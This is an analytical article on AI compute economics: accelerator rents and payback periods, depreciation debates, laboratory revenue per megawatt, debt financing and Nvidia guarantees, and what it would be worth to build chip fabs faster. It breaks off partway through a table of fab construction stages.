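EconoTimes does not name the index behind its figures, and they look uneven. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, yet its price is more than twice as high and rose by 14.7% in one week. Prices for immediate use can move quickly. Tunguz, a venture investor who follows an index from the data company Ornn, found that the B200's price rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks last spring.

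Most accelerators earn less than these prices suggest. SemiAnalysis says customers rent most capacity on privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer. Cloud companies seldom change their on-demand prices, usually only when their machines are full or idle. A payback calculation at $10.85 an hour would therefore apply to only a small part of the market.

### Which assumption matters most

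The next table changes one assumption at a time. The surplus is what remains after the owner recovers the $100,000, excluding any resale value of the chip or the building.

| Case | Payback | Surplus or loss over the useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: $4.00 an hour, 90% utilisation, six-year life | 3.8 years | +$59,000 |
| Rent of $2.36 | 7.3 years | −$18,000 |
| Rent of $6.75 for all six years | 2.1 years | +$189,000 |
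| Utilisation of 60% | 6.2 years | −$4,000 |
| Utilisation of 100% | 3.3 years | +$80,000 |
| Useful life of three years | Not reached | −$20,000 |
| Useful life of eight years | 3.8 years | +$112,000 |
| Electricity at twice the price | 4.2 years | +$43,000 |

The formula multiplies rent by utilisation, so the same percentage change in either has the same effect. A 25% cut in either lowers the surplus by $47,000. A 25% cut in useful life lowers it by $40,000, which is less because the owner also saves the running costs of the lost years.

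Rent matters most in practice because it varies most. A GB300 or the closely related B300 can rent for $4.00 to $10.85 an hour depending on the contract, whereas utilisation cannot exceed 100% and rarely stays low during a shortage. Electricity matters least, since even doubling its price delays payback by only about five months.

### When the rent falls every year

An owner who rents year by year starts at a higher price but bears the risk that it will fall. Suppose first-year rental income is R and rent then falls by a fraction g every year. After n years the accelerator has brought in

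total rent = R × (1 − (1 − g)^n) ÷ g

minus n years of running costs. As n grows, the total rent approaches R ÷ g but never passes it. If rents halve every year, for example, an accelerator can never earn more than twice its first year's rent, however long it lasts. An owner whose installed cost is higher than R ÷ g will never recover it. Running costs lower the limit further, because the owner switches the machine off once the rent no longer covers them.

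At $6.75 an hour and 90% utilisation, a GB300 earns $53,200 in its first year.

| Yearly fall in rent | Payback | Most the owner can collect after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1 years | No limit while the chip works |
| 20% | 2.5 years | More than $166,000 |
| 30% | 2.9 years | $128,000 |
| 40% | Never | $98,000 |
| 50% | Never | $80,000 |

The owner never recovers the $100,000 if rents fall by more than about 39% a year. Below that rate, even a steep decline delays payback less than might be expected, because so much of the income comes in the first two years.

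The prices of long and short contracts suggest roughly how fast the market expects rents to fall. A rent that starts at $6.75 and falls by about 22% a year averages $4.00 over six years. Owners probably expect a slightly slower fall, since they would want to be rewarded for the risk. Both rates are well below the rate at which they would lose money.

### The laboratory's side of the rent

A laboratory that rents accelerators has no purchase price to recover. It pays for computing month by month while collecting revenue from its customers, so it can profit from a megawatt of computing capacity almost at once. Its long-term risks are the research it must pay for before it has a model to sell, and rental contracts that may last longer than the demand for that model.

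In August, Patel said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that computing costs a laboratory $10–15 million per megawatt a year, while Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. At 480 accelerators per megawatt, the computing cost is $2.40 to $3.60 an hour for each accelerator. The example's $4.00 an hour works out to $16.8 million per megawatt a year, just above his range, and he noted that prices had begun to rise.

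The $50 million is plausible only for the computing that serves customers. Nishball and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $44 billion at the start of May. Patel says the company began the year with just under 2 gigawatts and will end it with more than 5, so with steady growth it would have had about 3 gigawatts in May. Revenue across the whole company was therefore about $15 million per megawatt, only slightly more than the rent.

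Patel estimates that laboratories use 40% of their computing to serve customers and 60% for research and training. On that split, Anthropic earned about $37 million per megawatt of serving capacity in May. It would have earned $50 million per megawatt if serving used only 29% of its computing. Patel was inconsistent about this figure, also mentioning $30–40 million and more than $60 million in the same conversation.

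At a 70% gross margin, just under Nishball and colleagues' estimate for Anthropic, revenue is 3.3 times the cost of serving its models, or $33–50 million per megawatt. This agrees with Patel, but the margin estimate is not independent evidence because he runs the firm that published it.

None of these inputs comes from audited accounts. The revenue figure is a recent month's sales scaled up to a year, and it may include money that Anthropic shares with the cloud companies that resell its models. The capacity, the split between serving and research, and the rent per megawatt are all SemiAnalysis estimates. Moderate errors in any of these inputs would change the exact multiple, but serving customers would still bring in several times the rent.

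Research takes up much of the difference. If 40% of a laboratory's computing serves customers, each megawatt serving them must bring in revenue of 2.5 times its rent, or $25–37.5 million, to cover the whole computing bill, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic's $37 million in May was just below the top of this range, which fits Patel's remark that the company began to make a profit in the second quarter.

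We can think of a laboratory's payback period as the time its customers take to pay for the research behind a model. Most research computing goes into testing ideas, and the final training run is a small part of the total cost. Patel says the main run for Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, which would cost at most $500 million. Based on the May figures, four months of all research and training computing cost $6–9 billion, and the income from serving customers would cover that in two to four months.

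The investment firm Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* argues that laboratories have only about four months to recover the cost of training a model before customers start moving to open models, which anyone can download and run. A laboratory paying $15 million per megawatt would just miss that deadline, while one paying $10 million would meet it comfortably.

Some owners of computing capacity have begun to take more of the laboratories' revenue. Patel says that SpaceX, which built its data centres before it had customers for them, rented capacity to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million per megawatt. He says it could recover its entire investment in a year. If GB300s cost what they do in the example, the accelerators and network would pay for themselves in under eleven months at $40 million per megawatt. Including the building, payback would take 1.3 years at that rate and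 2.1 years at $25 million.

Few owners can do the same. A typical cloud company needs a signed contract before a lender will finance its data centre, so it has to agree on a price long before the capacity exists. Patel therefore expects most computing to still rent for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027.

### How long an accelerator keeps earning

In the base case, the owner needs 3.8 years to recover the investment, which therefore depends on the accelerator still earning well in its fourth year. A company's accounts spread the purchase price over an assumed life, normally in equal yearly amounts (straight-line depreciation), so they do not show whether it will.

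Those assumed lives have grown longer. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) reports that Amazon extended the life of its servers from three years to four in 2020, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all moved to six by 2023, before most of the spending on AI. Among neoclouds, the newer companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, CoreWeave used six years, Lambda five and Nebius four.

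The choice of depreciation period has a large effect on reported profit. In the worked example, with the building's cost spread over 15 years, a six-year accelerator life gives a profit of $13,000 a year per accelerator and a three-year life gives $1,500, though the cash coming in is the same. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of using long lives to understate depreciation, and called it fraud, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*.

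The case for a life of two or three years relies on how fast new chips improve. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) compares accelerators with specialised Bitcoin-mining computers. Mining companies depreciated these machines over five years, but one analysis put their economic life at 16 months because more efficient models kept arriving. *Mind The GAAP Again* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) repeats the warning that AI hardware may lose its earning power much faster than straight-line depreciation implies.

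Bitcoin is an imperfect comparison. Its network issues a set number of coins however much computing power miners add, so each new machine takes income from the old ones. Demand for AI services, however, can grow with supply, though new accelerators improve fast enough to threaten the income of old ones. Nishball and colleagues found that the best GB300 setup produces about 17 times as many tokens per second as the best H100 setup and costs about 70% more to own and run, so a token from an H100 would cost about ten times as much.

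Nvidia's Rubin could similarly reduce what a GB300 earns. Nishball and colleagues calculated in May that cloud companies could rent out a Rubin chip for as little as $4.92 an hour and still earn their usual return. At that price, a given amount of computation would cost 60% less than on a GB300. To match it, the owner of a GB300 would have to cut the rent from $4.00 an hour to $1.60, which would leave $7,600 a year after running costs. If the rent fell to that level after two years, the accelerator would earn about $84,000 after running costs over six years, and the owner would not recover the $100,000.

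That will happen only if there are enough Rubin chips for everyone who wants them. While they are scarce, their owners have no reason to charge the minimum. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a customer could pay up to $12.25 an hour for a Rubin chip and get the same value as from a GB300. Rubin chips could therefore end up renting for more, rather than GB300s renting for less.

So far, shortage has had the stronger effect on older chips. *Charts of the Week*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, showed H100 and A100 rents falling through the spring and summer of 2025 before they steadied. SemiAnalysis then recorded a 38% rise in the price of one-year H100 contracts, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. It also found customers renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, some for another four years.

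The increase continued into the summer. H100 rents rose from just under $2 to almost $3 during 2026, according to figures from the research firm Silicon Data that 聯合新聞網 reported in August. EconoTimes' figure of $2.95 for late November suggests they have since levelled off, if the two indices are comparable. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, Andreessen Horowitz found in October that even the A100, launched in 2020, cost more to rent than it had in January. Rents for all the models the firm tracked were 9% to 143% higher than six-year straight-line depreciation would imply.

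Renters in China also seem willing to commit to old chips. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports a provider asking 84,000 yuan a month per server for a five-year lease, only 3% less than another quote for a one-year lease. The five-year lease would run until 2031, nine years after the H100's launch. But the two sides had not signed the lease, and US export controls make Nvidia chips unusually scarce in China.

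These prices are hard to reconcile with a life of two or three years for the H100. The rent has to cover running costs, which are $0.63 an hour for the GB300 in the example and should be lower for an H100, since it uses less power. Even at their low point in October 2025, H100 rents were nearly three times the GB300 figure.

An owner might still remove working chips to free up electricity for better ones. An H100 draws 700 watts, half as much as a GB300, so removing two H100s would free enough power for one GB300. At one-year contract prices of $2.35 an hour for an H100 and $6.75 for a GB300, the swap would add $2.05 an hour in rent, or about $16,000 a year. The GB300 and its network cost $68,700, so the replacement would take more than four years to pay off, even if the GB300's rent never fell.

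SiliconANGLE expects accelerators to move to less demanding work as they age. They would train new models for two years, answer users' requests for the next two, then process jobs that can wait. SiliconANGLE also predicted that hyperscalers would settle on a five-year life for them. Many of the companies it discusses are its sponsors or clients, but the 2026 rents support its main argument.

The rents cannot show how long a chip bought in 2026 will earn, because the A100 and H100 aged during a shortage, when the better chips that should have replaced them were hard to get. If supply catches up with demand before 2030, today's accelerators will face competition that those chips have not faced. Five years is a reasonable assumption for accounts, and the owner in the example would still make a surplus of $33,000. A lender would be wiser to check whether the loan could be repaid if the chip earned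 for only three years.

### Two large customers and falling token prices

Sceptics point first to the customers who rent the accelerators. OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about a third of this year's new computing capacity, by Patel's estimate, and both lost money until recently. If either stopped growing, its cloud suppliers would need other customers for a great deal of computing. The owner in the example breaks even over six years at $2.75 an hour, so a 31% fall in the rental price from $4.00 would remove the surplus.

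Customers other than the laboratories also want capacity, at least at today's prices. Patel says that almost anyone can rent a GB300 rack, run an open model on it and earn more than the rent. Nishball and colleagues describe start-ups that want large clusters but cannot get them on short contracts, and cloud companies that demand up to the full value of a one-year contract in advance. This is good evidence that the laboratories could leave some capacity to others without much effect on rents, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a third of new supply came onto the market at once.

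Token prices are a separate worry. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025, and Galaxy reports that 75% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, come from open models. Lichtenberg and Kumar (2026) add in *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs* that some customers are trying to limit their spending. Microsoft cancelled most of its direct licences for Anthropic's coding tool after employees' use became too expensive, and Uber spent its annual budget for such tools in four months.

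Revenue per megawatt can hold steady or rise when token prices fall, because token output per megawatt has risen faster than prices have fallen. After a two-thirds price cut, a laboratory needs three times the output to earn the same revenue. Nishball and colleagues measured a 14-fold increase in output from software improvements alone, on the same B300 chip running an open model. They say Anthropic's average revenue per token rose despite the cut, because customers moved from its cheaper Sonnet models to Opus.

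Competitors can use the same chips and much of the same software, so these savings would normally reach customers as lower prices. Nishball and colleagues argue that no laboratory has enough computing capacity to serve the whole market, so none has a reason to undercut the others. They also consider open models noticeably worse at professional work. The first argument holds only while computing capacity is scarce, and the second only while the laboratories stay ahead. Patel pointed out in August that both companies were holding back their best models for safety reasons, and that revenue per megawatt could stall or fall if rivals caught up with the models on sale.

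### Borrowed money and Nvidia's guarantees

Hyperscalers paid for most of the early construction from their own cash, but debt is becoming the main source of funding. Nishball and colleagues expect more than $7 trillion of AI debt to be outstanding by 2029, which would make it the second-largest market for asset-backed debt, after American mortgages. In August, Patel estimated that $11 trillion in total investment through 2029 would require about $5 trillion of borrowing.

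Borrowing increases the owner's return but makes a fall in rent more dangerous. Suppose the owner in the example borrows $75,000 of the $100,000 at 5.9% and repays it over five years. The payments are $17,800 a year, so the income of $26,500 covers them 1.5 times. If the rent falls from $4.00 to below $2.89 an hour, the income no longer covers the payments, and an owner without other funds defaults. An owner without debt would still earn money every month and could wait.

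Lichtenberg and Kumar warn that defaults could spread. Many loans are secured by accelerators, so if lenders seized and sold the chips after a default, the price of similar chips would fall, and so would the value of the collateral behind other loans. They also describe the investments that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make in one another as circular, because one company's spending becomes another's revenue. Investors share some of this concern. Asianet Newsable reported that shares of heavily indebted neoclouds fell sharply in October, even as the rents for their chips were rising.

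To limit their risk, lenders usually finance only 70–80% of the hardware's value and want income of at least 1.3 times the debt payments, according to Nishball and colleagues. Most also insist on a five-year contract in which a hyperscaler promises to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, so a fall in market rents hurts the lender only if the hyperscaler cannot pay. Lenders charge less when they have this kind of protection: CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan backed by Meta but about 10% on its unsecured bonds. However, hyperscalers cannot guarantee trillions of dollars of other companies' debt.

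Nvidia has started to provide guarantees itself. Under its typical six-year agreement, it promises to rent a neocloud's accelerators at a set minimum price if nobody else will pay more. In return, it receives a share of any rent above the minimum. In Nishball and colleagues' illustration, the minimum is $3.68 an hour in the first year and averages $2.36 over the six years. If a customer pays $6.75 an hour in the first year and Nvidia's share is 40%, Nvidia collects $1.23 of the $3.07 above the minimum and the neocloud keeps $5.52.

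The neocloud's expected return is 25.4% a year with the guarantee and 40.7% without it, but the company may be unable to borrow without the guarantee. If Nvidia has to rent the accelerators, the return is around zero or slightly negative, though the neocloud can still repay its loan. The result is similar in the worked example, where the owner charges $2.36 an hour for every hour of the year and collects about $94,000 over six years, slightly less than the installed cost.

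Sceptics consider sales that depend on Nvidia's financial backing the weakest part of the demand for accelerators. The buyers could not finance the chips without Nvidia's promise to pay if rents collapse, and Nvidia books the revenue years before it knows whether that promise will cost it anything. If it did have to pay, its own chip sales would probably be falling at the same time.

Nishball and colleagues answer that the guarantee serves customers who want to rent for a year or less and can afford to, but whose contracts are too short to satisfy lenders. The guaranteed minimum also averages only $2.36, 41% below the July price for a six-year contract, so rents would have to fall a long way before Nvidia paid much. They work for SemiAnalysis, which has a commercial interest in this market because it sells rental price data and advises lenders.

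Nvidia's disclosures suggest that revenue-sharing deals support only a small part of its sales so far. Tom's Hardware puts the disclosed amounts at $32 billion over several years, compared with revenue of $115.8 billion in the latest quarter alone. Nvidia's other guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, nearly two quarters of its current profit. Of that, $105 billion supports a single data-centre campus in Ohio, which will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. OpenAI will therefore still owe rent long after the first accelerators installed there have stopped earning.

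## What a faster fab would be worth

A leading fab costs tens of billions of dollars, but buyers pay far more than that for the chips it makes. Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean called this gap the "fab capex overhang" in a 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, and concluded that Nvidia could afford to subsidise entire new process nodes. If so, a company that could open a fab sooner, even at a much higher cost, might earn the extra money back many times over.

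### The 2025 estimate

TSMC had spent $150 billion on capex in five years, and Dwarkesh Patel and Dean assumed that Nvidia used 20% of TSMC's capacity. They spread the spending over five years of use, so Nvidia's share for one year was

$150 billion × 20% ÷ 5 = $6 billion

Nvidia's revenue for the year was about $200 billion, or 33 times as much.

The 20% looks about right. Nvidia spent $23.3 billion at TSMC in 2025, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*. That is 21% of the $110 billion in revenue TSMC expected for the year. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean consider the five-year life very cautious, because leading fabs stay profitable for longer.

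But the ratio of 33 compares Nvidia's entire revenue with only the depreciation of TSMC's fabs and tools. Nvidia paid TSMC almost four times that $6 billion of depreciation, because a foundry's prices also cover materials, staff, research and profit. Nvidia's revenue was about nine times what it paid TSMC. The estimate also leaves out the memory makers' fabs, although memory is the most expensive part of an accelerator.

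One reader of the essay agreed that the overhang was real but objected that the numbers could not show whether TSMC's existing plans would already meet demand for the N3 node. This is a good objection because a high ratio of revenue to capex shows that buyers could afford more fabs, but another fab's chips might not sell at the same price.

TrendForce (2026) reported that TSMC raised its N3 capacity from around 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to 160,000–175,000 in the second quarter. Orders still exceeded supply in June, and TSMC was planning price rises of up to 15%, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). Chiam and colleagues attribute most of the growth in accelerator demand for N3 to Nvidia's move from Blackwell, which uses the older 4NP process, to Rubin.

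### From $6 billion to $1.5 trillion

In August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel put a more ambitious version of the argument to Dylan Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. It has four steps:

1. The tools needed to make one gigawatt of chips a year cost $3–4 billion. With the building and its cleanroom, the fab capex is about $6 billion.
2. The fab makes a new gigawatt of chips every year. Over five years, the first gigawatt earns for five years, the second for four, and so on.
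3. By the end of the fifth year, the chips have worked for 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 gigawatt-years.
4. If each gigawatt brings in $100 billion of AI revenue a year, the total is $1.5 trillion, or 250 times the fab capex.

Dwarkesh Patel got the tooling figure by having a language model run SemiAnalysis' private model of the fab-equipment market, so outsiders cannot check the result. The figure roughly agrees with estimates Dylan Patel gave in March in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers, that the EUV machines to make them in a year cost $1.2 billion, and that lithography accounts for about 30% of the cost of an advanced chip. If EUV machines account for a similar share of tool spending, the full set of tools would cost about $4 billion. Both estimates rely on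 the same firm's data, so this is only a consistency check.

The $6 billion is better understood as the cost of shares in a large logic fab and a large memory fab than as the price of a whole fab. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the cost of a single fab at more than $20 billion, and a gigawatt a year needs only about 4,600 N3 wafers a month, less than 3% of what TSMC now makes. Packaging lines would probably cost extra. Even if the true figure were $12 billion, the ratio would still be 125, so the capex estimate matters less than the revenue estimate.

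The total of 15 gigawatt-years counts each year's chips as if they all started work on 1 January. If the fab produces them evenly through the year, they work for 12.5 gigawatt-years by the end of the fifth year. Culpium says fabrication and packaging take four to six months. With a six-month delay between starting a wafer and earning money from it, the total falls to about 10. But most of the chips still have years of work left when the count stops. If each gigawatt earns for five years, the fab's first five years of output will eventually provide 25 gigawatt-years.

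The choice of revenue figure matters much more. Anthropic's revenue peaked at $50 million per megawatt, or $50 billion per gigawatt, and Dylan Patel said the laboratories were heading toward $100 million per megawatt. The same 15 gigawatt-years are worth far less at the prices laboratories pay to rent computing.

| Yearly income per gigawatt | Income over 15 gigawatt-years | What the figure measures |
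|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1.5 trillion | Dwarkesh Patel's assumption |
| $50 billion | $750 billion | Anthropic's highest revenue from serving customers |
| $10–15 billion | $150–225 billion | Rent that laboratories pay |

Even the $50 billion applies only to the computing that serves customers. Across all its computing capacity, Anthropic earned about $15 billion per gigawatt in May.

### What remains after costs

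Dylan Patel objected that operating costs, data centres, power and installation take much of the revenue, and Dwarkesh Patel added the laboratories' research costs. Dwarkesh Patel halved the revenue to allow for these costs, which still left more than $100 for each dollar of fab capex. At rental prices, however, halving the revenue deducts too little to cover them.

The GB300 payback example gives a more detailed estimate. A gigawatt of equipment includes 480,000 accelerators and costs $48 billion to install and $2.4 billion a year to run. It brings in $15.1 billion a year at a rent of $4.00 an hour per accelerator. Over 15 gigawatt-years, the owners would collect $227 billion. They would spend $36 billion on running costs and $240 billion on five gigawatts of equipment, so they would be $49 billion short at the end of the fifth year.

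They would recover the rest later. Over a full six-year life, the owner of each gigawatt earns a surplus of $28 billion. The equipment bill also includes profits for Nvidia and its suppliers. These profits count toward the value of the fab's output because the companies would not earn them without the chips. If each GB300 earns them the same $28,650 profit as a B200, the total is $13.8 billion per gigawatt.

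Future income is worth less than money today, so it must be discounted. The owner in the example earns about 15% a year, so at a 15% discount rate the owner's surplus is worth about zero today, and only the $13.8 billion of chip profit remains. At 7%, a rate that might suit a safer investment, the surplus is worth $12.6 billion today and the total is $26.4 billion per gigawatt.

A fab that makes a gigawatt of chips a year for five years would then create $49 billion of value at a 15% discount rate and $112 billion at 7%, measured when it opens, or 8 to 19 times the $6 billion of capex. The corrections cut the original ratio of 250 by more than 90%, but at current prices and margins the fab would still be an excellent investment for the supply chain as a whole.

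### The value of one more gigawatt

Those figures assume that a new fab's chips would earn as much as existing chips do. They therefore use the average value of all chips sold rather than the marginal value, which is the value of one more chip. Customers with the most profitable uses for computing tend to outbid the others, so additional capacity goes to less profitable uses.

Anthropic's $50 billion per gigawatt is an average for one of the most successful users, and it depends on models that cost billions of dollars in research. Rent is a better guide to the marginal value. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) treats the rental price as the minimum value of an hour of accelerator time, reasoning that a company earning less than that from an accelerator would do better to rent it out. Its main estimate uses $2.40 an hour for an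 H100, and it tests values from $1 to $4.

The current rent for immediate use is higher than the $4.00 in the example. A one-year GB300 contract at $6.75 an hour brings in about $25 billion per gigawatt a year. Chips from a fab ordered today would arrive too late to earn that price. Wei, quoted in Stratechery, said that TSMC's 2026 capex would add almost nothing to supply that year and a little in 2027, and that he was planning for 2028 and 2029. A long-term contract price is a better guide to what chips from a new fab will earn.

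Even the long-term price could be too high, because new capacity pushes prices down. Suppose data-centre owners rent out 100 gigawatts at $15 billion per gigawatt a year, for a total of $1,500 billion. If capacity grows by 10% and the rent falls by 5%, they collect $1,568 billion. The ten new gigawatts rent for $14.25 billion each but raise the owners' total income by only $6.8 billion each. If the rent falls by 10%, the total drops to $1,485 billion, and the new capacity leaves the owners as a group worse off.

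Customers gain what the owners lose on the existing capacity. In the first case, customers save $75 billion on the original 100 gigawatts. To the whole economy, an extra gigawatt is still worth about what it rents for, but a company that already owns a lot of capacity has less reason to pay for more.

Dylan Patel says that if chip supply were unlimited, an H100 that rented for about $2 an hour in 2024 would be worth $1 an hour once Blackwell chips were plentiful and $0.70 once Rubin chips were. Owning one costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, so its owner would lose money at either price. But in March 2026, laboratories were signing contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. On his figures, more than half of that rent came from scarcity. *Photons = Tokens* also expects margins on chips to shrink as supply catches up and a market for used accelerators develops.

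One company that opens a fab early can sell its chips at the shortage price, but if every chipmaker did the same, that price would disappear, along with much of the profit that was supposed to pay for the faster construction.

### When another input sets the limit

A new logic fab also needs enough memory, packaging and electricity to turn its wafers into working accelerators. Using Dylan Patel's wafer counts, the number of gigawatts that the industry can add in a year is the smallest of

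- N3 wafers ÷ 55,000
- memory wafers ÷ 170,000
- the gigawatts' worth of chips that packaging lines can handle
- the gigawatts that new data centres can power

Suppose there are enough N3 wafers for 10 gigawatts a year and enough of everything else for 12. Two new fabs, each able to supply one gigawatt a year, would raise output to 12 gigawatts. A third would not raise it further until memory, packaging or power expanded. Its wafers could go into phones and other products, but those sales would bring in much less.

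At every stage of chipmaking, losing one input can stop production further along the chain even when every other input is available. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD reports that chip production can require more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

An input that limits production can be worth far more than its price. Dylan Patel said that anyone who could persuade ASML to sell them an EUV machine for $400 million should buy it, wait and resell it for over $1 billion. He estimated that making a gigawatt of chips a year takes about three and a half machines. At $13.8 billion of value per gigawatt, each machine would add $3.9 billion a year if EUV machines were the only constraint. A buyer would pay close to that only if all the other inputs were already available.

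### What one month is worth

The value of opening a fab a month earlier depends on what happens at the end of its profitable life.

In one case, the whole income stream moves forward. The fab earns high profits for five years from whenever it opens, so opening a month early adds a month of income at the start and removes a month at the end. The gain comes entirely from receiving the money sooner. If F is the net value of a year's output, r is the yearly discount rate and L is the number of profitable years, then

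gain from one month = (F ÷ 12) × (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

With five profitable years, the gain is half of a month's value at a 15% discount rate and 29% at 7%.

In the other case, high profits end on a fixed date whether or not the fab is late. The date might be when other new fabs end the shortage, for example. A month lost at the start is then lost for good, and opening a month earlier adds a full month's output:

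gain from one month = F ÷ 12

A fab that makes a gigawatt of chips a year makes about 83 megawatts in a month, or 40,000 accelerators. Rented at $10–15 million per megawatt a year, these would bring in $4.2–6.3 billion over five years, or about $5 billion at the middle of the range. The accelerators and their data centre would cost $4 billion to install and another $1 billion to run for five years, which would use up nearly all of this gross income.

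The net value includes the profits of Nvidia and its suppliers, and any surplus the owner makes over the chips' full life. With the earlier estimates for F, it is $1.15 billion a month at a 15% discount rate and $2.2 billion a month at 7%.

| Time saved | Whole income stream moves forward | Shortage ends on a fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| One month | About $0.6 billion | $1.15–2.2 billion |
| Six months | $3.6–3.8 billion | $6.9–13.2 billion |
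| One year | $7.4–7.8 billion | $13.8–26.4 billion |

The discount rate has little effect on the value of opening a fab early if all of the fab's income arrives sooner. A higher rate reduces the present value of each gigawatt but increases the share of that value lost by waiting, and the two effects nearly cancel. Opening early also means paying for the fab earlier, but a month's interest on $6 billion is less than $0.1 billion.

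A fab that opens during the current shortage is probably closer to the second case, because customers want chips now, and rival fabs and newer nodes will arrive regardless of when this one opens. The second column may still be somewhat high. A chip made shortly before the shortage ends would rent for less during most of its life, so buyers who expected this would pay less for it. Nobody knows when the shortage will end, and if it lasts well beyond 2030, a short delay would look more like the first case.

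### How much extra to pay for speed

For a fab with capex of $6 billion, finishing a month early could justify paying about 10% more if all the income arrives a month sooner, and 19–37% more if output lost to a delay would never be recovered. Finishing six months early could justify paying 60% more in the first case and more than twice the normal cost in the second. These are upper limits for the supply chain as a whole, since paying the full amount would leave no gain from the speed.

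The limits fall quickly if profits shrink before the fab opens. Suppose that by then Nvidia can charge only twice what a chip costs it, and data-centre owners earn no more than the 15% they require. If suppliers keep their current margins, the chip profit falls from $28,650 to $9,450 per accelerator. Each month saved would then be worth about $0.2 billion if it moved the income stream forward, or $0.4 billion if the month's output would otherwise be lost. The builder could justify paying only 3–6% more for each month saved.

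The comparison also assumes that the extra money would in fact buy time, which is not true of every step in building a fab.

Some TSMC customers already pay for speed on a smaller scale through hot runs, in which the foundry moves an urgent order ahead of others in the production line. Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm production capacity to almost reach limit by 2026* reports a JPMorgan survey in which some customers offered 50–100% more than the regular price for a hot run. These orders accounted for about 10% of capacity. The practice predates the current shortage of N3 wafers. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Received Urgent Orders from Chinese Clients* (2024) describes offers of up to 40% extra.

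The size of the premium gives some idea of why customers want the chips sooner. The two processor dies in a B200 cost Nvidia about $900, so doubling the wafer price would add $900 to the cost of a chip that sells for $32,000. At a 15% discount rate, receiving the $32,000 one month earlier is worth only $375, so a rush order would have to cut 2.4 months from the usual four to six months of production to pay for itself. A customer who pays double probably expects to lose sales by waiting, so the hot-run premium is weak evidence for the second case. JPMorgan did not name the customers, and some may have needed only a few wafers quickly.

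Hot runs mostly change the order in which customers receive their chips, so they do not show what a faster fab would be worth. Zuhair, in *TSMC’s Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay*, points out that constant rush orders also make the production line less efficient and mistakes more likely. This could reduce total output.

Data-centre owners face a similar choice when they buy power equipment. Newkirk and colleagues compared ways to power a data centre with 100,000 H100s. Connecting to the grid usually gave the cheapest electricity but could take five years, whereas they expected a solar and battery system to take two. They added the rental value of lost computing time to each option's cost and ended every comparison in the same year, so a later start meant less total output. At a rental price of $2.40 an hour for each H100, a month of delay costs about $175 million.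 Including this cost, solar power with direct-current wiring was the cheapest option in 85% of US locations. At the median location, it beat the grid as long as an accelerator-hour was worth at least $1.61.

Newkirk and colleagues count the full rent as lost and do not subtract the price of the accelerators. That makes sense for a company whose chips are already sitting idle, because it has paid for them and cannot get the time back. It overstates the loss for a company that can delay buying the chips or use them elsewhere. The value of a faster fab likewise has to be net of costs, because if the fab opens late, nobody has yet paid for the chips it would have made.

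Dwarkesh Patel and Dean make a similar argument about gas turbines. They expected the largest manufacturers to sell about 100 gigawatts of turbines for $100 billion over five years. If data-centre companies paid double to get them sooner, they would spend an extra $1 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt of accelerators rents for $0.8–1.25 billion a month, so paying double would be worthwhile for an owner with idle chips if the turbines arrived a month or two earlier.

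A foundry would receive only a small part of the value of opening its fab sooner. A 4NP wafer costs an estimated $17,000, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* gives a rumoured price of $30,000 for an N2 wafer. If N3 prices are between the two, TSMC would receive $1.0–1.8 billion for the wafers needed to make a gigawatt of Rubin chips. At its current gross margin, one month's share of those wafers would earn it $60–100 million in gross profit, compared with at least $1.15 billion for the whole chain if the output would otherwise be lost. TSMC would therefore have little reason to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for each month saved unless its customers covered most of the cost.

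## How a fab is built, and where the years go

Opening a fab one month earlier could be worth more than a billion dollars to the supply chain, but Wei keeps telling analysts that there are no shortcuts. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he gave his usual schedule of two to three years to build a new fab and another one to two to ramp it up to full capacity. In July he gave a longer figure of five to seven years, but that includes developing a new process node, so it does not apply to another fab for an existing node such as N3.

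### The order of work

The builder first needs a site, permits, and enough power and water. It then lays deep foundations, which keep vibration away from the machines, and puts up the outer shell. Inside, contractors build the cleanroom, a sealed hall where fans and filters constantly remove dust. They also install the pipes that supply pure water, gases and chemicals. Technicians then install the machines, connect each one to these supplies and adjust it until its results match a reference, a step called qualification. Finally, the fab runs test wafers through the whole process.

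TSMC does not break its totals down by stage, so the months in the table are assumptions chosen to fit a fab that takes two and a half years to build and a year and a half to ramp.

| Stage | Months | What has to be ready first |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and shell | 0–12 | Site, permits and design |
| Cleanroom, pipes and power | 8–18 | Roof and walls over the first area |
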